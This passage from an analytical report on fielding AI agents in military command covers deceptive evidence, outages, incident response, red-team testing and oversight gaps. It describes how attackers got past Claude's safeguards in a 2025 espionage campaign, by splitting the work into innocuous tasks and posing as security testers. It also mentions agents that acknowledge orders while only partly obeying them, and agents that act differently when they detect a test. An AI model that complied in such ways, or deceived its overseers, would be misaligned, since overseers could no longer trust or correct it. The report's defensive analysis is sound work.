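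To check whether reports are independent, staff have to trace each one back to how its evidence was first collected, however many agencies have passed it on. A drone video, an intercepted call and a patrol's sighting have separate origins, but reports from three agencies that all rely on the same informant share a single origin.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule that uses only the reports' contents can always tell copies from independent confirmation. In the invented cell, two identical warnings could justify either 32% or 81% confidence, depending on where they came from, which their text doesn't show.

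Bara also measured the effect of ignoring that history. A small language model repeatedly read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue, and Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent. Ranges meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so 94% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. A method that accounted for the common source kept that rate between 85% and 94%.

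### How agents' summaries hide a common source

Agents reword what they read, which makes copies of the same report harder to recognise. In the invented cell, the reader agent and an ally's agent might each summarise the same informant's message, and a third version might come from memory a day later. The fusion agent would then see three differently worded warnings that all came from one message.

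In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used software that compares wording to look for such copies among news articles. The software matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. They also gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had little evidence except the reports. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

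| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports used different words, and 36% when a note explained that they were rewrites of one story. Removing suspected copies before the model saw them worked better for phi4, which then accepted 14% of rewritten false claims instead of more than half. But the test that detected those rewrites recognised only 17% of the related articles that journalists had produced in their ordinary work.

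Newer models can calculate probabilities well if they are told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 problems with known correct probabilities, and the prompts stated how far the reports depended on one another. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further guidance. When told to count each source only once, they followed the instruction and their answers got worse, with a typical error of about 21 percentage points. A headquarters therefore shouldn't rely on a blanket rule against double counting. It needs to tell the model how the reports are actually related, which a deceiver tries to hide.

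Models also differ in how they weigh evidence. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which sources disagreed. When they swapped the sources' track records, GPT-6 Sol always switched to the source with the better record, but the independence of the evidence changed its choices by less than one percentage point. For GPT-5.4, track record changed choices by 6 points and independence by 70. If the invented cell replaced the fusion agent's model, the agent might weigh the same sources quite differently.

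### True reports that give a false picture

An enemy can mislead agents with selected true information, which passes every check on individual reports. In the invented cell's case, the enemy could let a drone see real fuel trucks near the village and let an informant meet real air-defence soldiers there. The agents might then infer that a battery is nearby, though no report mentions one.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether truthful evidence could lead agents to accept 1,090 rumours from six news events. They arranged truthful fragments into posts that suggested each rumour without stating it. In one case the posts mentioned hostages in a café and a count of 13 people, and the agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance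 stayed above 50% when five agents voted or another model reviewed their reasoning.

The experiment measures how readily models accept unsupported conclusions, not how often they are wrong, because some of the rumours may have been true. A separate program that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim improved decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. Similarly, the invented cell's fusion agent could mark the battery as inferred until a report describes one.

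### Whether more sensors defeat deception

A different kind of sensor can test a report without relying on its source. If the invented cell has one warning and a second, independent sensor finds nothing, the probability of an attack drops from 32% back to 5%.

Supporters of agents want software to order such checks automatically. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, describe agents that instantly send a better sensor when a cheap one picks up a vague signal. Their company, Scale AI, sells this kind of software, but others support the idea too. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents can switch sensors when one degrades and remember which worked best in which conditions. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) tests software that estimates how far to trust each sensor. The software detected a compromised sensor whose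 false objects otherwise entered the shared picture.

*Analytic Abduction* (2026) counters that no method of reasoning can completely prevent deception by an adversary who knows how the other side reasons. Such an adversary can choose what to let the other side observe. It can imitate another actor, keep the evidence so ambiguous that nobody decides, or feed the other side a plausible but wrong explanation until that side is confident enough to act.

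Suppose the invented cell marks a battery on the map only when a camera, a heat sensor and a radio receiver agree. One inflatable decoy with a heater and a transmitter could satisfy all three. Each sensor's signed report would have a separate history and accurately describe what that sensor detected, but all three reports would depend on the same decoy. Bara's analysis allows for this, since records of origin cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

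Agents may also fail to use contradictory evidence they already have. In another test, Ullah and colleagues disguised the intruders by showing the models pictures of drones built from preserved birds. With GPT-6.1 Sol acting as commander, the model sent no defender after an intruder in 61% of its decisions, up from 16%. It also received each contact's speed, and many intruders flew faster than any bird can. A one-sentence warning about the disguise reduced the rate to 25%, but giving that warning requires someone to know about the disguise. The test used only five starting positions, so these rates are rough.

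More types of sensors make deception harder, because the enemy has to imitate every signal at the same place and time. A decoy that must also move, receive supplies and transmit radio traffic for a week costs much more than an inflatable one. Varying which sensor makes the check should also help, since the enemy can't prepare for a selection rule it doesn't know. Faster data fusion is less useful by itself, because software can combine three reports that repeat the same false information in seconds, while a patrol sent to check might need an hour to arrive.

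Checks also use up drones, patrols and analysts' time, which is partly what decoys are meant to do, according to El Español. The invented cell should save its best checks for reports that could change a high-stakes or irreversible decision.

### Showing the commander what remains uncertain

Some doubt will usually remain after checking, and a summary can easily hide it. "Three reports confirm an attack" would mislead the commander of the invented cell if all three came from one informant. A better display would give a 20 to 32% probability of an attack, name the informant, and state that no other sensor has been used to check the reports. It should give a range because the chance of forgery is itself a guess.

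A report should include both the estimate and the observations behind it. In one experiment in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), combining agents' reported probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the original specifications to a model did so in all 60.

The commander might reasonably move the convoy at 32%, or even 20%, if a detour adds an hour and an ambush would kill people. But the enemy may have forged the warning to draw the convoy onto the southern road, so a patrol should check that road before the trucks leave.

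## Keeping command working when links, computing or agents are lost

To check a doubtful report, the hypothetical planning cell needs a link to a patrol, and a computer that can compare the patrol's answer with the map. An enemy who fails to deceive the agents could still jam the link or bomb the computer. The staff may also have to cut off an agent they suspect the enemy controls.

### Attacks and outages from 2022 to 2026

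On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker knocked tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe off Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker got into the management network through a misconfigured remote-access device, then sent the modems legitimate commands that overwrote data they needed to connect. Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

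The attack did not affect government customers whom Viasat managed directly. But KA-SAT also served Ukrainian military and police units, according to The Stack. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Ukrainian official who spoke of a "huge loss in communications" as the war began. Those units may have used the consumer part of the network, the part the attacker reached. A headquarters that rents a commercial link should find out who can send management commands to its equipment, because encrypting its messages would not stop an attack like this one.

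Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has failed without any attack. In July 2025 it went down along the whole Ukrainian front for two and a half hours, and units flew combat missions without video, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. A Starlink executive quoted by the Kyiv Independent blamed the company's own software. In August another outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). The network had also struggled in tests that April, when the Navy used it to control several vehicles at once. A headquarters could therefore overload a satellite link by adding agents at the far end.

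At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Claude for some intelligence functions. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Iranian news agency called the Bahrain strike deliberate and cited the site's support for enemy military activities. The effect on US military computing is unknown.

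AWS customers often keep copies in separate data centres within one region, so that one can take over if another fails. These strikes defeated those plans by disabling two of the three UAE locations at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that damaged sites in both countries were still mostly offline more than six months later. Some customers' data is permanently lost, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). The news site EnterpriseAM recovered quickly because it could move to another region and restore missing data from its own local systems.

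### How small losses add up

The invented cell needs four services to send an order: a satellite link, a data store, a model server and a service that checks permissions. If each is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available at once about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). If each is available 90% of the time, this falls to about 66% (0.9⁴).

| Arrangement | All needed services available | Time lost per day |
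|---|---|---|
| Four services at 99% each | 96% | 0.9 hours |
| Four services at 90% each | 66% | 8.3 hours |
| Three services at 90% each, after removing one dependency | 73% | 6.5 hours |
| Four services at 90% each, one with a local copy that is also at 90% | 72% | 6.7 hours |
| Four services at 90% each, all with such copies | 96% | 0.9 hours |

Removing a dependency helps about as much as duplicating it and leaves less equipment to guard. The invented cell could remove one by running the permission checks on its model server, in separate software that the model can't alter.

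A local copy of a service helps less if both fail together. If the service and its copy are each down 10% of the time, and half of that downtime comes from power cuts that disable both, at least one is available about 95% of the time, compared with 99% if they failed independently. A local copy therefore needs its own power supply and preferably its own building.

Local copies can also weaken security. For example, a copy of the permission service that is cut off from headquarters may keep accepting an agent whose permission headquarters has since revoked. Permits that expire quickly limit this danger, but they stop legitimate agents from working if the link stays down.

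### Late messages and conflicting maps

A link that works now and then can cause more confusion than one that is plainly dead, because agents on both sides keep working from different information. Suppose that the invented cell loses contact with a forward post for two hours. Four things can go wrong:

- Plans go stale. The planner may send a convoy over a bridge that the enemy destroyed an hour ago. Each plan should list the facts it depends on, and the software should suspend the plan when one of them becomes too old.
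- Maps diverge. The cell moves an enemy battery east while the forward post deletes it. If the software simply keeps the newest entry when the link returns, it may erase the better-supported one. It should keep both, with their sources, until an analyst chooses.
- Tasks are repeated. The tasking agent receives no reply and sends its order again, so the transport company sends two convoys. A unique number on each order lets the receiving software discard duplicates.
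- Tasks disappear. The planner asks the post for a patrol just as the link fails, and neither side follows up. The request should stay on the planner's list until the post confirms that the patrol has gone.

Agents may also make a shortage of computing power worse. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small flaw causes agents to repeatedly replan and pass tasks around until the traffic strains the system. A bad link could start the same loop if every missing reply prompts a new plan. The agencies recommend limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

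The commander's knowledge of the agents also becomes outdated. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, points out that a correction based on old information may make no sense in an agent's current situation. Sahoo proposes that agents send short status summaries on a schedule. An agent that misses one could then take only reversible actions until contact resumes.

### When staff suspect an agent

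The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise watching for changes in an agent's permissions, unusual tool use, degraded performance, and differences between what it reports and what it does. Sahoo would also send agents small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders, to check that they still respond. An agent's acknowledgement is poor evidence that it has obeyed. In Sahoo's hypothetical drone mission, for example, a commander tells the agents to ignore a false target, and one acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target.

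Staff should freeze an agent's authority before they investigate, because the investigation may take hours. They should also copy the logs before they restart anything, because restarting can destroy evidence. In the invented cell, the response might go like this:

- 02:00, signs. The permission software reports that the reader agent has tried three times to use the order-sending tool. An analyst compares two of its summaries with the original reports and finds that it left out a warning about the southern road.
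- 02:05, freeze. The duty officer stops all agents from sending orders, cancels unused permits and phones the transport company to hold a convoy due to leave at 04:00.
- 02:15, revocation. Staff remove the reader's key from the registry, so other agents and tools refuse its messages. They radio the change to the forward post, which has its own copy of the registry.
- 02:30, evidence. Staff copy the logs, the reader's memory and the documents it opened to storage that no agent can change.
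- 03:00, fallback. Analysts start reading the most urgent reports themselves, and the commander sends essential orders by phone.
- 04:00, return to a known state. The logs show that the reader opened a hostile document on Monday. Staff reinstall the agent from a signed copy and restore its memory from Sunday, since any later backup might contain a false note.
- 06:00, tracing. Using the history attached to each report, staff find that the reader's summaries since Monday affected 30 map entries, six plans and two orders. They check the orders first.
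- 12:00, re-admission. The reader gets a new key and works alongside the analysts, but no other agent uses its summaries. If it performs well for a day, staff let it handle low-stakes reports, and then gradually the rest.

The same document could hijack the reinstalled agent, so staff must block the document and fix whatever let it through before they readmit the agent. Real recoveries may take much longer, especially if staff have never rehearsed them or can't tell from the logs when the trouble began.

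An enemy could also trigger false alarms to make the staff shut down a healthy system, so Sahoo proposes five levels of response, from normal work to a complete stop. The invented cell could let software restrict one agent automatically but leave the decision to freeze the others to an officer. Alarms should go to a person, because agents that defend themselves from a peer they find suspicious may look suspicious to other agents. Sahoo warns that this could spread until the operators lose control of the whole group.

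### What the staff can fall back on

A fallback mode is a simpler way of working, prepared in advance, that command switches to when it can't trust or reach the agents. The main options have quite different weaknesses.

| Fallback mode | What it can still do | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller local model | Summarise reports and draft simple plans | A server and power on site | Usually less capable, and may be easier to hijack |
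| Fixed rules | Carry out familiar tasks, such as routine resupply | Very little computing | Cannot handle a situation that nobody foresaw |
| Human staff | Judge unfamiliar situations | Trained people, maps and radios | Slow, and there may be too few people |

In a War on the Rocks essay, a writer with experience of military cyber missions argues for local models because enemies can cut or corrupt the connection to a supplier's remote model. The writer runs dozens of agents at home on consumer hardware. A hobby project is weak evidence about combat, and its agents use a Chinese model, which the Pentagon could not use without a waiver. Still, the project suggests that the hardware for a modest fallback is affordable.

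Human staff are the most flexible fallback, but a headquarters that has cut its staff may not have enough people. In the army exercises described earlier, about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000. At that ratio, the same 20 people could do only about 1% of the work without the software. A fallback plan should therefore list which tasks to abandon first.

Those 20 people may also be out of practice. An officer who approves an agent's routes every day no longer works out the fuel, timing and road space, and a newcomer may never have learned how. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, by the army reservist who led CSIS's study of AI-assisted staffs, warns that untrained users tend to substitute models for critical thinking. It does not measure how fast planning skills fade. Shipping companies had to retrain crews in traditional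 navigation near Hormuz, which suggests that unused skills do fade.

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, argued that US forces should seek "degradation dominance", meaning they should learn to operate well enough with damaged systems. The invented cell could test whether it can do this by working without its agents on one unannounced day each month and recording how long each plan takes and what mistakes the staff make.

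### The CSIS study of AI-assisted staffs

Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, compared how three ways of organising a staff around agents would perform if China tried to disrupt them. In the Networked design, each staff section works with its own agent. In the Relational design, groups of agents draft competing plans and a commander chooses between them. In the Adaptive design, a small staff and its agents revise plans continuously as results come in. Jensen and Strohmeyer found the Adaptive design the most effective and resilient.

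The study did not test how a real staff works after losing access to its agents. According to the full text, *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (2025), the researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini more than 200 texts on doctrine, staff history and social theory. The models helped develop the three designs, then assessed them against a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. Small groups of experienced officers discussed the results in three workshops.

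The three models gave each design 90 scores, averaging 4.39 for Adaptive, 3.90 for Relational and 3.59 for Networked. The differences were statistically significant, but scores from only three models are far from 90 independent opinions. Relational also scored highest against the landing, at 4.60 to Adaptive's 4.23. The published averages also appear to contain an error, because Adaptive's scores for the three scenarios average 4.23, not 4.39, if each scenario counts equally, though Adaptive would still come first.

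Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". The Pentagon's AI office funded the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells agents to the military. The study's account of how each design could fail is more useful than its scores. The Networked staff could break down if its agents lost contact with one another, the Relational staff would depend on a few highly trained people whom an enemy could target, and the Adaptive staff might wait for updates that jamming had delayed. Exercises that cut links without warning would test the designs much better.

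### Whether cut-off agents should continue

An article in War on the Rocks argues that agents should keep pursuing the commander's intent when they lose contact, as armed forces expect of human subordinates. If agents always stopped, an enemy could halt an operation just by jamming its links. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a convoy halts on an exposed road.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners favour having agents stop by default and refer uncertain situations to a person. A cut-off agent can't learn that the commander has cancelled its order or that the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. An enemy who has already deceived an agent could also jam its link so that nobody can correct it. A human subordinate might notice that the original order no longer makes sense, and would have to answer for the decision afterwards. The War on the Rocks article accepts that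 agents are not answerable in this way, and would make commanders responsible for all the risk.

The better choice depends on what the agent is doing and how quickly its information goes out of date. Suppose the invented cell has a second tasking agent at the forward post. The commander could let it keep supplies moving on three approved roads for six hours after losing contact, and stop convoys at places chosen in advance. It could not order an attack or send units anywhere new. After six hours, the senior officer at the post would take over. If the front was moving quickly, the commander might allow only one hour.

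## Testing the system and deciding whether to field it

Six hours of independent work at a forward post is a lot to allow an agent that nobody has tried to attack. A red team, a group authorised to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, can supply some of the missing evidence. For the invented planning cell, a sound test would go in this order:

1. Define the harm that matters, such as a convoy on a road the commander did not choose, or six hours without a usable plan. The staff should write down how much of each they would accept before the test starts, because they will be tempted to relax the limits once they see the results.
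2. Give the red team realistic access and time. A hostile state may have stolen the model's weights, and it can prepare for months. A red team with only a week can make up some of that time if it gets the agents' instructions, tool descriptions and permission rules on the first day.
3. Attack the whole system as well as each model. A test of single agents would miss boundary laundering, which arises only when one agent passes text to another. Analysts and the commander should take part without knowing which reports are hostile. Since agents may behave differently when they detect a test, the material should look like an ordinary day's work.
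4. Let the attackers adapt. They see what each attempt did and revise it, while the defenders leave the system unchanged so that the results stay comparable. Then the defenders repair what failed and the attackers start again.
5. Repeat the test after every update, including a change to an agent's instructions. Attacks that once worked are worth keeping, but on their own they show only whether someone has fixed the old problems.
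6. Record the effect on the mission. If 95 of 100 simulated convoys arrive on time without an attack and 76 arrive with one, the attack has cost the cell a fifth of its performance. A count of hijacked agents would not tell the commander that.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) finds that neither the Pentagon's manual for testing AI nor the security framework Congress ordered makes red-team attacks a formal phase of model testing, so a system could pass on ordinary performance and still be easy to attack. The manual's approach centres on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. Each military service decides how many trials are enough.

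### What a clean result proves

Suppose the red team makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one success would have exceeded 95%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

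Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, mentioned earlier, used 129 environments. If 129 independent trials produced no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, or one attempt in 43.

To lower the limit to 0.1%, the red team needs 2,995 attempts without a success, the point at which 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.05 (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999). The short rule gives 3,000. One success among them would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and the team would then need about 4,740 attempts in total, with no further success, to bring it back to 0.1%.

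If one run of the invented cell takes ten minutes, 2,995 runs would take almost 21 days on one test copy, or about two days on ten. People who invent and revise attacks are much slower. At two hours per attempt, a team working around the clock for a week would make 84 attempts, and if none succeeded, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 3.5%. The headquarters therefore needs thousands of automated attempts to measure resistance to known attacks, and a smaller effort by skilled people to find new ones.

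The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. The commissioned test of Claude Code described earlier ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful injection. Treating all 720 runs as independent gives a limit of 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is equivalent to only 72 independent trials, and the limit is about 4%.

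The targeted attack that followed usually worked, which no one would have expected from either figure. The calculation covers only attacks like those in the test. If one in ten of the enemy's attacks is of an untested kind that always works, the true success rate is at least 10%, however many clean trials the headquarters has run. An enemy that discovers that this kind always works will use it every time.

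The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that existing evaluations of agents may be sensitive to minor changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". A red team can reduce the problem by varying the wording, the tools and the order of events, but it will miss variations its members haven't thought of.

### DARPA's SABER programme

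SABER is the Pentagon's main public effort to test military AI by attacking it under realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) hypothesises that a red team combining physical, electronic, cyber and AI-specific attacks should assess battlefield AI systems more effectively than a team without those techniques. Bastian, the programme's manager, planned two series of exercises over 24 months, each lasting nine months and including four experiments. In the first series, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle navigating rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous helicopter-type drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions.

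The scoring would be useful for staff software too. It combines the system's performance under attack, as a fraction of its normal performance, with the time and money the red team spent on the attack. A vehicle that averages 20 km/h normally and 8 km/h under attack would have a performance ratio of 0.4. Time and cost belong in the score because a weakness that takes an afternoon to exploit is more urgent than one that takes a year. However, the published formula seems to contain an error. For the drone, it uses the rate of failed missions under attack, so the red team's score would fall as its attacks improved.

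DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives a planned start of early November 2025, so the first series of exercises should be over or nearly over if the programme kept to its schedule. Participants need secret clearances, and DARPA must approve anything they publish, so the lack of public results is not evidence that the systems did well or badly.

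Even excellent results in DARPA's exercises would leave most of a planning cell untested. DARPA excluded language models from the exercises, which also excludes prompt injection. It told bidders it was not interested in cyber attacks on the defenders' command nodes. It also told them to assume that the vehicles and drones operate independently, so the exercises may not show how an error spreads between agents. Improving the defences is outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share what it learns.

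Some of SABER's method would still apply to the invented cell. Its red team works with several levels of access, from a full view of the system to much less, so DARPA can see how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge. The same comparison for the cell would show how much damage an attacker could do with a stolen copy of the agents' instructions.

### The Army's memo on its new command platform

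A system can also fail a test before anyone attacks its AI. In September 2025 the US Army had a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk".

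Chiulli's reason was that an adversary could probably gain lasting, undetected access. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the platform kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. According to Stone, one of these had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to assess. Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

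These flaws are ordinary, but they would undo most of the protections an agent system needs. Least privilege protects little if every user can see everything, and staff need logs to trace what a hijacked agent did.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and mitigating vulnerabilities. Anduril, which leads the project, said the memo described an outdated version of the system. Both answers are plausible, since early assessments are meant to find vulnerabilities. But in December 2025 Congress was considering whether to withhold half of the programme's money until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

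By July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division was using NGC2 in a simulated battle in the Mojave Desert. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review, and that Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences over the past year. During testing, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

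That is an improvement on a platform without logs. But the officials Axios quotes describe the checks and don't say how many attacks got through, so an outsider still can't tell how secure NGC2 is. The Army is expanding the platform anyway. According to DefenseScoop (2026), it chose Anduril in June to lead work on the common data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion.

### The GAO's review of ten projects

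The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of Pentagon AI on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
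- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer is less alarming than it sounds, because testing is meant to find risks, and the six teams may have looked harder than the other four. The third answer is worse, because test results describe the version that the testers attacked. Without monitoring, nobody may notice when an update or a new enemy technique has made the results obsolete.

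Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, which are non-binding guidance.

The office meant to help such projects had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. A council where parts of the department share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they faced during the gap. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither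 by 22 October.

### Caution or speed

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth took nearly the opposite view, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate when they inhibit rapid fielding, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

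There are reasons for caution besides the weakness of current tests. A headquarters that depends on agents may be unable to stop using them when someone finds a flaw, especially if it has already cut its staff. Users also need time to learn where a system fails. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that soldiers will have to decide when to use AI systems, and that deciding well requires testing and training. The argument for caution is that a few months' delay would do less harm than discovering a weakness in the middle of a war.

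Supporters of rapid fielding can answer that existing planning methods also fail, and that if slow or poor plans get people killed, waiting for better tests does too. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* describes an Air Force experiment in which people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best reached 97%. At a 2026 exercise in Morocco, an officer told CBS News that a decision that might once have taken two or three hours had taken three minutes (*AI warfare is here*, 2026).

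Those results measure speed and the quality of plans, not resistance to attack, and the Air Force comparison compares the best machine with people in general. Security is a better argument for fielding software quickly. Newer models have generally resisted prompt injection better than older ones, so a force that takes six months to approve an update has the weaker defence during that time. Some flaws also appear only in use. Soldiers testing NGC2 found that they had to type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and the Army had the login redesigned.

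Much of the delay comes from getting permission to run the software rather than from red-teaming. Courtney reports that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months, and that one service doesn't have to look at another's evidence. The Navy could have to test from scratch a model that the Air Force has already certified for a very similar job. Shared standards of evidence would save time without removing any attacks from the test.

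The case for fielding quickly is therefore strongest for updates to agents that already have a narrow job, and weakest for proposals to give agents new authority. A new model may bring new weaknesses, so even an update needs a short test, but the agent's permissions limit the damage while longer testing continues.

### A decision for each task

Courtney proposes testing riskier systems more thoroughly. Chatbots and document summaries would get an automated check within 72 hours, intelligence aids and logistics tools would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's certification, and targeting systems would need a full assurance case. This is sensible, but the reader agent in the invented cell might get only the quickest check, even though every later agent depends on its summaries.

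Suppose a red team that knows the agents' full instructions has attacked each of this cell's tasks 300 times. The results below are also invented.

| Task | Result of 300 attempts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search stored reports | No leaks | Field now |
| Summarise outside documents | 12 summaries omitted or changed a key fact | Field for sorting, but an analyst reads the original before it affects the map or a plan |
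| Add enemy units to the map | 9 false entries passed the checker | Field, with entries marked unconfirmed until a person checks the source |
| Draft supply routes | 6 drafts used a road the attackers chose | Field as drafts, and compare them with staff plans for a month |
| Send supply orders | No unapproved orders | Field on three approved roads, with the commander's approval |
| Send attack orders | No unapproved orders | Do not field |

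Taken literally, the Five Eyes advice would rule out every task in the table, because even the stored reports are sensitive. The invented cell's staff would then have more pages than they can read. The red team should also compare the reader agent's 4% failure rate with how analysts do without it, by giving them the same 300 documents to read at wartime speed. If the analysts miss as much, or never reach half of the pile, the agent is worth having for sorting.

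Sending supply orders is a closer decision. Suppose each convoy waiting for orders has a 0.5% chance per hour of being destroyed by shelling, and the tasking agent shortens the wait by two hours. Using the agent then saves about 1% of convoys. But even if 300 attack attempts in testing produced no unapproved orders, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt. At that rate, if the enemy makes one attempt per convoy and every success destroys a convoy, the attacks would destroy about as many convoys as the agent saves.

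If 3,000 test attacks all failed, the upper limit on the estimated success rate per attack would fall to 0.1%, but an enemy who made ten attempts per convoy would bring the risk back to about 1%. Restricting the agent to three approved roads probably helps more than further testing, because a hijacked order could then send a convoy only along roads the commander already considers acceptable.

The tasking agent did equally well with attack orders, but a possible error rate of 1% is too high to justify using it for them. A wrong attack can kill people and cannot be reversed. The agent would also save only a minute or two, since a person has to examine the target anyway and can then send the order by radio.

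Each approval should name the model version, tools and permissions that the red team tested, and an officer who will monitor the agents' performance. When a new model arrives, the invented cell's staff could run the stored attacks overnight and give the red team a day to try new ones. If no serious attack succeeds, the new model would take over the same tasks with the same limits while the full test continues. Adding a new tool or a fourth road would have to wait until that test is finished.

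## Defending against an adversary that runs comparable agents

The enemy may be testing the same new model as the staff. If both sides run orchestrated agents, the advantage depends on what each uses them for, and agents could favour the attacker in one kind of contest and the defender in another. In one kind, both sides search software for flaws, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to repair them. In another, the defender tries to find and remove an intruder already inside a network. In a third, two staffs compete to make good decisions sooner.

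### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented attack by agents is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

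The group had built its own orchestration software around Claude Code. The software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate agents, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told the model that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation and the choice of which data to take. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing their work. At that ratio, one person could run about 25 intrusions at once.

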